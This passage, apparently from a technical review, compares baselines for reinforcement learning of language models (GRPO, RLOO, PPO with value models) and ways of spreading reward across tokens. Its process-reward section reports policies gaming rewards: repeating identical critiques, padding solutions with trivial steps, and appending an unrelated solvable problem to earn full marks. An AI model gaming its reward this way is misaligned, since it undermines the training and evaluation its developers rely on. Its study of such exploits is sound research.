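GRPO's division changes how much each prompt influences the update. For problems with one decision and one right choice, Kaddour's formulas imply that the average update's size is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$ without the division and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. Compared with a prompt the policy solves half the time, one it solves 1 percent of the time then has 4 percent as much influence without the division and 20 percent with it. Lambert describes this as a trade-off, because the division favors prompts with nearly uniform results, but some of those are hard problems where a single success is very informative.

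Dividing by the group's standard deviation is riskier with preference scores. Suppose four answers score 2.01, 2.00, 1.99 and 2.00. Their standard deviation is about 0.007, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.4, 0, −1.4 and 0, as it would for scores of 4, 2, 0 and 2. Differences that may be only reward-model error then produce a full-sized update. With 0-or-1 rewards and groups of up to 16 answers, a group with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, which limits how much the division can amplify differences.

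Wei and colleagues saw the problem in Pendulum, a simulated task of swinging up a pole, where rewards are continuous. With 25 actions per episode, the largest group standard deviations eventually became hundreds of times the smallest, and GRPO with division by the standard deviation fell behind GRPO without it.

RLOO and GRPO also apply the KL penalty differently. According to Lambert, RLOO subtracts the whole answer's penalty from its reward, so drift at one token lowers the advantage of every token. GRPO normally adds a separate penalty for each token to the loss, so the penalty for drift applies only to the token where it occurs.

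### When every answer gets the same reward

If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, all the group-based advantages are zero. At a success rate of 0.9, this happens in 66 percent of groups of four and 19 percent of groups of 16. Those answers take as much computation to generate as any others, but their rewards add nothing to the policy update. With a value model, the steps in those answers could still get different advantages. Ties are rare with preference scores, because a reward model almost never gives two different answers exactly the same score.

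The more general drawback is that every step in an answer gets the same credit. In the earlier four-step answer, the algebra slip and the step that fixed it got the same positive signal, and only averaging over many answers can distinguish them.

### RLOO against PPO on human preferences

Ahmadian and colleagues also tested RLOO in their 2024 preference experiments. The table below shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each method's answer to the reference answer. The table also includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

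| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Value model as baseline, λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

With four answers per prompt, RLOO led PPO by 10 to 32 points. The largest gap is probably due more to that PPO run than to value models in general, since its replies averaged only 16 tokens and RLOO's about 60. The third row, which also uses a value model but without bootstrapping, is a fairer comparison, and RLOO led it by 7 to 12 points. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check the GPT-4 verdicts against human judgements or study whether the policies were exploiting the reward model.

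Later comparisons with preference rewards don't consistently favor training with or without a value model. In the experiments on frozen value models, whether PPO or GRPO did better depended on the starting model, and in the customer-service dialogues both collapsed. A group average is therefore a reasonable default for short replies, but the 2024 margins don't reliably predict how much it would gain over a well-tuned value model today.

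### Mistakes that the model later corrects

Cost is not the only argument against value models. Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI described in 2025, trained with the average reward of several answers as its baseline. According to aicatnews' *Kimi k1.5*, a summary of Moonshot's report, the developers assumed that ordinary credit assignment does harm in long chains of reasoning. The argument runs as follows:

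1. A long chain of reasoning often contains a wrong turn that the model later notices and repairs.
2. An accurate value model predicts a lower chance of success after the wrong turn, so that step gets a negative advantage.
3. Training then teaches the policy to avoid such steps, and it gets less practice at exploring and recovering.
4. If only the final answer counts, the whole successful chain gets positive credit, including the detour.

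This describes single answers correctly, but the conclusion doesn't follow for the average update. In the four-step example, a baseline of 0.5 throughout the answer discourages the slip as strongly on average as exact values, but with more noise. Exact credit also gives the repair +0.6 instead of +0.5.

A better version of the argument is that the policy gradient can discourage a detour too early. The true value of a detour depends on how well the current policy recovers from it, so the value is low when recovery is rare, even if the policy could learn to recover more often. This is a problem for exploration with both kinds of baseline. A value model could make it worse by learning to assign low values to anything that looks like a mistake, including mistakes the policy usually repairs.

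Supporters of step-level credit reply that most steps in an answer don't affect its chance of success, so training has to find the few that do. VinePPO's results support this view, since VinePPO estimates step values by sampling and beat GRPO on maths problems. But those answers had at most 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room for long trial and error. Uniform credit can also discourage exploration. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed attempt may contain useful steps, yet its negative advantage penalizes every token.

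### A model of gradient direction

Both baselines are used to estimate the same gradient, so the choice depends on how much noise and bias each adds. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the batch size, how much PPO relied on its value model, and the length and complexity of the task.

Their analysis considers only the direction of the gradient, because common optimizers largely cancel changes in its length. It uses two numbers for each method. The alignment $c$ is the cosine similarity between the method's average gradient and the true gradient. It equals 1 for GRPO without the division and is usually lower for PPO with $\lambda < 1$, because value errors bias the average. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of its average. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected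 cosine similarity with the true gradient is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch shrinks the noise term but cannot raise the result above $c$. Write $q = (c_{\text{PPO}}/c_{\text{GRPO}})^2$ for the squared ratio of the two alignments. Setting the expressions for the two methods equal, squaring both sides and solving for $B$ gives the crossover:

$$B^* = \frac{q\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-q}$$

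If PPO has the lower alignment and $B^*$ is positive, PPO's batch gradient is closer to the true gradient at batch sizes below $B^*$, and GRPO's is closer above it. If $B^*$ is instead zero or negative, GRPO's is closer at every batch size.

For illustration, suppose GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$, while a PPO run that bootstraps heavily has $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$. Then

$$B^* = \frac{0.81\times 4{,}000 - 2{,}000}{1-0.81} \approx 6{,}500$$

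A PPO run that bootstraps lightly might have $c = 0.98$ and $\nu = 3{,}000$, which moves the crossover to about 21,000. The table gives the expected cosine similarities.

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 4,096 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 16,384 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

With light bootstrapping, PPO and GRPO are almost equal over a wide range of large batches, so an experiment would probably not detect a difference. If a longer task made every noise scale ten times larger, both crossovers would occur at batches ten times larger.

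Wei and colleagues checked the formula on simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient closely. They measured $c$ and $\nu$ at one large batch size and predicted the cosine similarity at smaller ones. The median error was 0.003 for HalfCheetah, the running robot, and 0.015 for Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO after the first few hundred updates, but it had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the value model added bias without reducing noise, so the formula would predict higher cosine similarity for GRPO at every batch size.

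### Where the training runs crossed over

Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths problems and a 4-billion-parameter one on terminal tasks with up to 64 turns. Automatic checks set all the rewards. PPO used one attempt per prompt, and GRPO used up to 16. PPO also used the length-adaptive $\lambda$, where a higher $\alpha$ means less bootstrapping. The table shows average test scores at each batch size.

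| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
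| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO performed best at small batch sizes in both tasks. At large batch sizes, GRPO overtook the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO in maths and tied with the others. This matches the direction model, in which the methods differ only in bias once the batch is large enough.

Every run on a task had the same number of updates, so smaller batches also meant less data. A maths run with batches of 4 trained on 3,200 answers, while one with batches of 4,096 trained on 3.3 million. The results show that a value model helps when attempts are scarce. They don't show that small batches would still favor PPO if training ran for longer. GRPO was also at a disadvantage at a batch size of 4 because each group had only two answers. When rewards are 0 or 1, two answers to the same problem get the same reward at least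 half the time on average, and the policy then learns nothing from them.

The control tasks are a cleaner test of the effect of length, because only the number of actions changes. The number in each cell below is the smallest batch size for which the stated result held at that size and every larger size tested.

| Actions per episode | Pendulum, α = 0.1 | Pendulum, α = 1.5 | HalfCheetah, α = 0.1 | HalfCheetah, α = 1.5 |
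|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| 25 | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | PPO ahead at the largest |
| 200 | GRPO ahead from 65,536 | PPO no longer ahead from 65,536 | PPO no longer ahead from 256 | PPO ahead at the largest |

Longer episodes mostly delayed or prevented GRPO's lead, as did the more complex robot. This fits the linear bound on gradient variance, which allows noise to grow with length. The evidence from language models is weaker. PPO stopped leading at a batch of 2,048 attempts in the terminal tasks, compared with 1,024 or 256 in maths, but the two settings differ in model, reward and training setup as well as length. The terminal tasks also weren't tested with batches between 512 and 2,048, so PPO's lead could have ended anywhere in that range.

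The value model saved compute mainly at small budgets. In the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 attempts per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Adding the 50 GPU-hours of value pretraining brings PPO's total to 141, still less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 attempts, the scores were tied and GRPO used less compute. In maths, GRPO reached the highest average score with batches of 1,024, and larger batches used more compute without improving it.

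The experiments used only two small language models, and Wei and colleagues didn't vary the size of the value model. In the terminal tasks, they trained each combination of method and batch size once, for nine runs in total, so the error estimates cover repeated tests of the same trained model but not differences between training runs. The value models also received information hidden from the policy, including the grading tests in the terminal tasks. In maths, removing that information changed the average test score by at most 0.3 points, but Wei and colleagues report no such check for agents. None of the runs used a reward model trained on preferences.

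### Tasks with one attempt per prompt

Group baselines are awkward for agents because attempts at the same task can differ greatly in length. A group can't enter training until its slowest attempt finishes, and by then the policy may have changed several times. Some tasks, such as a conversation with a live user, also can't be repeated. A trainer can instead use a value model, the average reward on other prompts, or a stored success rate for each prompt.

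Hou and colleagues chose a value model for SAO, their single-attempt method. At 128 attempts per update, SAO scored 97.3 on AIME 2025 and 74.8 on BeyondAIME, compared with 93.5 and 70.8 for GRPO with the same token filter. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the scores were 29.8 and 27.0. PPO led in the terminal tasks at batch sizes in this range. A version of SAO with only the token filter was 0.7 points ahead of GRPO on each of the two AIME-style sets, so most of SAO's lead on those sets depended on the improvements to value training.

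FlashREINFORCE, from the chip company NVIDIA, uses no value model and one attempt per prompt. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the whole batch, which usually contains 128 different prompts. The method makes two further changes:

- It averages the loss within each attempt before averaging across attempts, so a long attempt has the same total weight as a short one.
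- It discards a whole attempt if the policy has changed too much since generating it. The measure compares each token's old and new probability and averages over the attempt. A token that has moved from 0.50 to 0.55 contributes about 0.005, and the limit on the average was between 0.001 and 0.01.

The first change matters because failed attempts are often longer. With two right answers of 1,000 tokens and two wrong ones of 3,000, the average reward in the batch is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Weighting every token equally gives the wrong answers three times the total weight of the right ones, whereas weighting every attempt equally gives both groups the same total weight. When Hu and colleagues switched a run to equal weight per token, answers grew from about 2,600 to 3,900 tokens within 150 updates, and 45 percent hit the length limit.

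Averaging within each attempt penalizes a long wrong answer less per token than a short one, which is why Dr. GRPO removes the same kind of averaging from GRPO. In FlashREINFORCE's longest run, however, answers became shorter over 6,000 updates.

The most informative experiment compared two baselines using the same loss and discard rule: the batch average, with 128 prompts and one attempt each, and the group average, with 32 prompts and four attempts each. On a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, the batch average was 0.4 points ahead over 30 evaluations and the group average was 0.2 points ahead over the last seven, both within normal variation. Training used only problems that the model initially solved 20 to 80 percent of the time, which helps the batch average because it gives every prompt the same baseline. If half the prompts had a success rate of 0.9 and half 0.1, the mean square advantage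 would be 0.25 with the batch average, but 0.09 with each prompt's exact success rate as its baseline.

FlashREINFORCE also has larger leads over GRPO. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with it and given a Python tool averaged 67.1 on three maths sets after 800 updates, compared with 60.3 for GRPO. Since group and batch averages did equally well with the same loss, the 6.8-point gap probably comes from the loss and the discard rule.

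A further comparison with published results is less convincing. On a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, FlashREINFORCE averaged 38.0 over five benchmarks with half as many attempts as GRPO, which averaged 36.3. But FlashREINFORCE led by 9.6 points on OlympiadBench, and without that benchmark GRPO's average would be slightly higher. Hu and colleagues did not test a value model and acknowledge that one could assign credit better across the turns of a task.

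A third option is to remember how often the policy has solved each prompt. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SPO++*, store weighted counts of successes $\alpha_x$ and failures $\beta_x$ for each prompt and use

$$\hat v_x = \frac{\alpha_x}{\alpha_x+\beta_x}$$

as the baseline. A result's weight shrinks by a factor of 0.875 with each new version of the policy, so a result from eight versions ago counts about a third as much as a new one. SPO++ keeps equal weight per token but subtracts the token-weighted average advantage. In the example of two short right answers and two long wrong ones, this gives +0.75 and −0.25, so the totals balance again.

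SPO++ learned faster than the earlier method SPO, both in the text-based household tasks of ALFWorld and in maths with a Python tool. However, Ruan and colleagues used models of at most 2 billion parameters and did not compare SPO++ with a value model. Hou and colleagues found that averaging each prompt's last eight rewards, a simpler form of memory than SPO++ uses, did far worse than a value model. Stored success rates also require prompts to recur, and SPO++ needs an initial estimate of the success rate for every prompt.

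### What large open-weight models use

Some published recipes for large open-weight models use a value model, and others don't. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO, as Lambert notes. R1's success made GRPO popular, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a recent counterexample. It has 750 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active for each token, and Hou and colleagues report that its agent training used SAO. At least one very large run has therefore used a value model again, for tasks where each attempt takes a lot of compute. Neither model's use of a method shows that the method was the better choice, since the main evidence for SAO over GRPO comes from a 30-billion-parameter model.

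### A decision procedure

1. Find out whether the policy can attempt each prompt several times. If it can't, use a stored success rate where prompts recur, or a batch average where they are similar in difficulty. If prompts are new and vary widely, or credit across many turns matters, pretrain a value model.
2. For short replies scored by a reward model, start with RLOO and four answers per prompt. Don't divide by the standard deviation unless the software sets a minimum for it. No study has measured where PPO and group baselines cross over with preference scores, so a value model has to prove its worth in a direct comparison.
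3. For long answers and agents, work out how many attempts each update can include. With a few hundred or fewer, try a value model first. With several thousand, try a group baseline first. These thresholds come from models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and harder tasks may need larger batches before the group baseline catches up.
4. In between, measure the noise. Split a batch into two halves of $n$ attempts, keeping groups together, and compute the cosine similarity $s$ between their gradients. The direction model implies a noise scale of about $n(1/s-1)$. With $n = 1{,}024$ and $s = 0.2$, that is about 4,100. A batch much smaller than the noise scale leaves room for a value model to help, while a much larger one leaves little.
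5. If a value model looks worthwhile, pretrain it, use observed rewards as its targets and bootstrap lightly, with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Then compare its predictions on new answers with the average reward of other answers to the same prompts. If the average predicts better, use the average. *EVPO* automates a similar choice by switching baselines according to explained variance.
6. Compare the remaining candidates by the total cost of reaching the same score. Include value pretraining, and for agents also include the time each attempt spends in its sandbox.

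## Spreading the final score over the answer

A trainer can keep PPO and its value model and divide the reward model's score among the tokens instead of placing it all on the last one. This reward redistribution shortens the delay between a token and its reward, but a poor division can change what the policy learns.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewards for partial progress can easily backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

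Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards each action with the change in potential. Without discounting, the extra reward is

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The same policies are best with or without these extra rewards. No other kind of extra reward guarantees this in every environment. With a potential, riding in a circle earns no extra reward, because the cyclist loses on the way back what it gained on the way out.

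*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the changes also cancel over a whole answer, leaving the original total plus the final potential minus the starting potential. The starting potential is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it can't affect which answer is best, but the final potential can. In Grześ's example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The extra rewards make the worse ending look better, by 1,000 to 110. Setting the potential of every finished answer to zero prevents this.

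Leaving the KL penalty aside, a safe redistribution of the score $R(x,y)$ is then

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) & t < T \\ R(x,y) - \Phi(s_T) & t = T \end{cases}$$

These rewards add up to $R(x,y) - \Phi(x)$, which equals the original score if the prompt's potential is zero. If the total differed from the score by an amount that depended on the answer, the policy could get a larger total for an answer with a lower score.

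### Splits that depend on the finished answer

Several methods for RLHF divide the score only after the answer is complete, so a token's share can depend on later tokens. Such a share is not a change in potential, because a potential can depend only on the prefix. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) justifies these splits with a simpler argument. If the shares always add up to the original score, every policy keeps the same expected total reward, so the best policy stays the same.

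The argument is correct about totals, but PPO credits each token only with the rewards from that token onwards. This assumes that a token can't affect earlier rewards. When the split depends on the finished answer, later tokens do affect the shares of the score given to earlier ones.

Suppose a trainer divides every score evenly among the tokens, and the policy can stop at token 10 or continue to token 20. Both answers score 1. If the policy stops, the last token gets one tenth of the score, or 0.1. If it continues, the rewards from token 10 onwards add up to 11 twentieths, or 0.55. PPO therefore pushes the policy toward the longer answer, although both are equally good. With negative scores, it would push the policy toward the shorter one. This problem remains at $\lambda = 1$ but doesn't arise when each token's share depends only on the text so far.

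### Attention weights

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score using the reward model's own attention weights. These are the numbers that determine how much each token contributes to the network's internal representation at another position. The method, attention-based credit (ABC), takes the weights that the last layer uses at the final position, averages them over the layer's attention heads and rescales them to add up to 1 over the answer. A token with weight $\alpha_t$ gets

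$$r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\,R(x,y) \quad\text{plus}\quad (1-\beta)\,R(x,y)\ \text{at the last token}$$

where $\beta$ here sets how much of the score to spread. The reward model already computes these weights when it scores the answer, so the method needs almost no extra computation.

The paper's proof covers a version that keeps the full score at the end and adds the attention shares on top, so the total reward is twice the score. Doubling every score leaves the best answer unchanged but halves the relative weight of a KL penalty. The mixture above avoids this by keeping the total constant. Chan and colleagues say their proof doesn't cover $\beta = 1$, where the whole score is spread according to attention, but the equal-total argument does.

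The experiments compared ABC with the usual final reward and with an even split of that reward over the answer. The film-review task used a sentiment classifier's output as the reward, while the other two tasks used reward models trained on human preferences. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task and policy | Final reward only | Even split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
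| Summaries, GPT-J 6B | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, ABC matched the best result of ordinary RLHF in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, the difference between the two was within the margin of error. In dialogue, splitting the score evenly across tokens accounts for most of the gain, even though an even split contains no information about which tokens mattered. An automated judge preferred ABC's dialogue answers to those of ordinary RLHF 69 percent of the time.

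The length experiment also suggests that much of the benefit comes from shortening the delay before the reward. Chan and colleagues had GPT-2 write reviews of fixed length ranges, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. Ordinary RLHF often collapsed at the longer lengths, while every method that spread the reward, including the even split, stayed stable. They did little tuning, so a better-tuned baseline might also have been stable.

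GAE offers a possible explanation. Suppose a 150-token answer scores 1, $\lambda$ is 0.95 and the value model predicts 0 throughout. Giving the whole score at the last token adds about 0.0005 to the first token's advantage, while splitting it evenly across the tokens adds about 0.13. Raising $\lambda$ would have a similar effect without changing the rewards.

Attention weights are never negative, so ABC can't give credit of opposite signs to a good phrase and a bad phrase in the same answer. The weights also don't reliably measure how much each token affects the score. In an example from Cao and colleagues, ABC assigned much of the credit for a positive film review to the final full stop.

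### Shapley values

Cao and colleagues instead divide the score with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. In their method, Shapley credit assignment rewards (SCAR), the players are the parts of the answer. Each part's share is how much the score rises when that part is added, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added.

Suppose an answer has two spans. Span A scores 0.2 alone, span B scores 0.6 alone, and together they score 1.0.

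| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B, then A | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The shares add up to 1.0, the original score. SCAR assigns each share to the last token of its span and can leave part of the score at the end of the answer, as ABC does.

The same example shows how PPO can go wrong with such a split. After A, B raises the score by 0.8 but is credited with only 0.7, because A gets part of the value that they create together. Suppose the policy could instead write span C, which scores 0.75 alone and 0.95 with A. C adds 0.75 whether it comes before or after A, so its share is 0.75. PPO would then favor C over B after A, although the answer with B scores higher.

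The sign of a share also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point, because SCAR defines the score of an empty answer as zero. If every other score in the example were 1 lower, A's share would become −0.2 and B's would become +0.2, so A would appear harmful.

Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of parts: 1,024 for 10 parts and about a million for 20. For longer answers, Cao and colleagues reduce this number by using phrases or sentences as the parts. They also use Owen values, which approximate Shapley values by arranging the parts in nested groups and treating other groups as single blocks. The number of scoring calls then grows with the square of the number of parts. For summaries from a 1-billion-parameter policy, 1,000 training steps still took 48 GPU-hours with single tokens as the parts, but 7 with phrases. Each version was run once, and the rewards were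 similar.

The experiments used the same three kinds of task as Chan and colleagues, with five random seeds. The table gives the average reward on test prompts after training.

| Task and policy | Final reward only | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

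SCAR had the highest reward on every task, but independent judgements show smaller gains. In summarisation, its reward gap of 2.75 over ordinary RLHF would correspond to a 94 percent preference on the reward model's scale, but a language-model judge preferred SCAR's summaries only 61 percent of the time. In dialogue the figure was 56 percent.

SCAR's win rates against ABC were nearly as high, at 60 and 55 percent, which suggests that ABC was only slightly better than ordinary RLHF in these runs. The even split also did worse than a final reward in dialogue here, but it did better in Chan and colleagues' experiments. The evidence for spreading the score is therefore less consistent than either paper alone suggests.

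### Scoring text that the reward model never saw

To score a combination of spans, SCAR replaces the missing spans with blanks and passes the result to the reward model. The human comparisons used to train the reward model didn't include such texts, so its training gives little reason to trust these scores. In *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Zhang (2025) criticises earlier methods for scoring partial answers outside the reward model's training distribution and presents SCAR as a solution, but SCAR's blanked answers are outside that distribution too.

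Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SCAR works only if the reward model can score partial text meaningfully. They describe a better way to score the chosen spans, which is to keep them fixed while the policy fills in the rest many times. This would take much more computation, as do other methods that sample continuations to estimate each step's value. SCAR also doesn't suit automatic checks based only on a final answer, because any response would fail with that answer removed.

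*RED* (2024) avoids blanks by scoring only prefixes. Each token's reward is the change in the reward model's output when that token is added:

$$r_t = r(x,y_{\le t}) - r(x,y_{<t})$$

The rewards add up to the score of the finished answer minus the score of the prompt alone. This is potential-based shaping, where the potential is the reward model's output, except that the finished answer has a potential of zero. It therefore avoids PPO's problem with splits that depend on later text.

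RED's weakness is that an ordinary reward model's scores for unfinished answers carry little information. In the example summary from the 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's work, RED would give the second token +0.40 and the third −1.38, but neither number reliably measures the token's contribution. Nikulkov's extra loss terms, which made reward models much more accurate on half-finished answers, might make this kind of redistribution more useful.

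Some newer methods divide the advantage instead of the reward. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) multiplies each token's advantage by a weight that rises with the token's relevance to the reward and averages 1 over the answer. If half the advantage is distributed by relevance and the rest evenly, a token with twice the average relevance gets a weight of 1.5, and an irrelevant one gets 0.5. *S2T-RLHF* divides credit among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence, with the sign set by the whole answer's advantage. The shaping theorem doesn't cover either method, because each token's advantage multiplies a different gradient direction, so redistributing credit can change the average gradient even if the total stays the same.

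### Token rewards from a preference-trained policy

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, obtain token rewards from a second language model. They first train it with DPO, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Their method, reinforced token optimization (RTO), then runs PPO with the reward

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

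and adds an ordinary reward model's score at the last token. A token that DPO made more likely earns a positive reward. The second term is the usual KL penalty.

The connection with shaping comes from the policy $\pi^*$ that would be best under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. If $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected reward, after the penalty, that any policy could reach from state $s$, then

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

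where $r_t$ is now the original reward. The left side is thus the original reward plus a change in potential, with $V^*$ as the potential. If DPO found $\pi^*$ exactly, its log-ratios would be a safe redistribution. In practice, DPO learns from comparisons of whole answers, so the data never test the credit for individual tokens directly.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that token rewards can greatly shorten the search for the best answer. Suppose answers are 20 tokens long, with two options for each token, and an ideal policy gives one answer a probability of at least one half. The search may need about a million samples with only a total score, but four are enough with token rewards, because the learner can rule out a prefix once its probability is too low. The proof assumes that the token rewards are the ideal policy's exact log-probabilities, which a real trainer doesn't have.

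The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard, adjusted for style. SimPO is another method that learns directly from preference pairs.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.5 | 14.5 |
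| PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, all rewards moved to the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO, total restored to the reward model's score | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The clearest evidence for redistribution is the gap between RTO and the version that puts all the reward on the last token. Both give each answer the same total reward, yet RTO scored 5.9 points higher on one benchmark and 7.2 points higher on the other.

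RTO changes the training goal because it adds the sum of the DPO model's token rewards to the reward model's score. The variant in the last row subtracts that sum at the last token, which undoes the change. The results were about the same, so most of the gain seems to come from how the rewards are distributed across tokens. The comparison with PPO is harder to interpret because PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and RTO used a 1-billion-parameter one. RTO also matched PPO with about an eighth of the data.

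### Process reward models

A process reward model rates each step of an answer, for example by whether a line of algebra is correct. Redistribution divides a score that already exists, whereas these ratings are new information, and adding them to the reward changes what the policy is trained to maximise. If every acceptable step adds 0.1 to the reward, 20 such steps add 2 and five add 0.5. The policy can then increase its reward by adding unnecessary steps, as the cyclist did by riding in circles.

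The new information can be valuable. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which detailed human feedback on parts of an answer gave better results than feedback on the whole answer. *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a study of how policies exploit process reward models, cites evidence that these models improve mathematical reasoning when combined with a search over possible solutions.

Reward exploitation has also appeared during training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to judge answers and write critiques, with a process reward for matching human critiques and an outcome reward for reaching the right judgement. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

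*ScalePRM* (2025) based 40 percent of the reward on the average score of a solution's steps and 60 percent on a verdict on the whole solution. The reward and the number of steps both rose steadily during training. Averaging may not remove the incentive to add steps, because easy steps dilute bad ones. A solution with one wrong step in four averages 0.75, and adding six trivial correct steps would raise the average to 0.9.

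Policies can also exploit rewards based only on the outcome. In another *ScalePRM* experiment, the reward model judged only the outcome and had no rules about the answer's format. Policies learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that they could solve, which earned full marks.

A trainer could use a process reward model's scores as potentials and reward only the change in potential from one step to the next. Extra steps would then add nothing to the total reward, if the finished answer's potential is zero. The policy would still be trained to maximize the final score, and the step scores would affect only how quickly it learns. *ARCA* (2026) describes a related method, PSPO, that applies potential-based shaping to outcome rewards.

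### What remains for the value model to predict

Shaping still requires predictions. Klassen notes that, under any policy, shaping subtracts a prefix's potential from its value. If the potential equaled the true value, the value model would only have to predict zero, but choosing that potential requires already knowing the true values.

A little algebra shows what an imperfect potential does. If $\hat V'$ is the value model trained on the shaped rewards, its one-step prediction error is

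$$\delta_t = r_t + \big[\hat V'(s_{t+1})+\Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[\hat V'(s_t)+\Phi(s_t)\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the original reward. GAE therefore gives the same advantages as it would without shaping if the value model predicted $\hat V' + \Phi$. An error in the potential that the value model doesn't correct therefore has the same effect as an error in the value model's own predictions. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a similar result for Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action: shaping has the same effect as starting with different value estimates.

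A potential that leaves the best policy unchanged can still slow learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of a potential depends on the initial value estimates and the size of the original rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase this benefit. RED uses the reward model's output for unfinished text as its potential, so at a low $\lambda$ it could cause the same collapse into short answers as a value model copied from the reward model.

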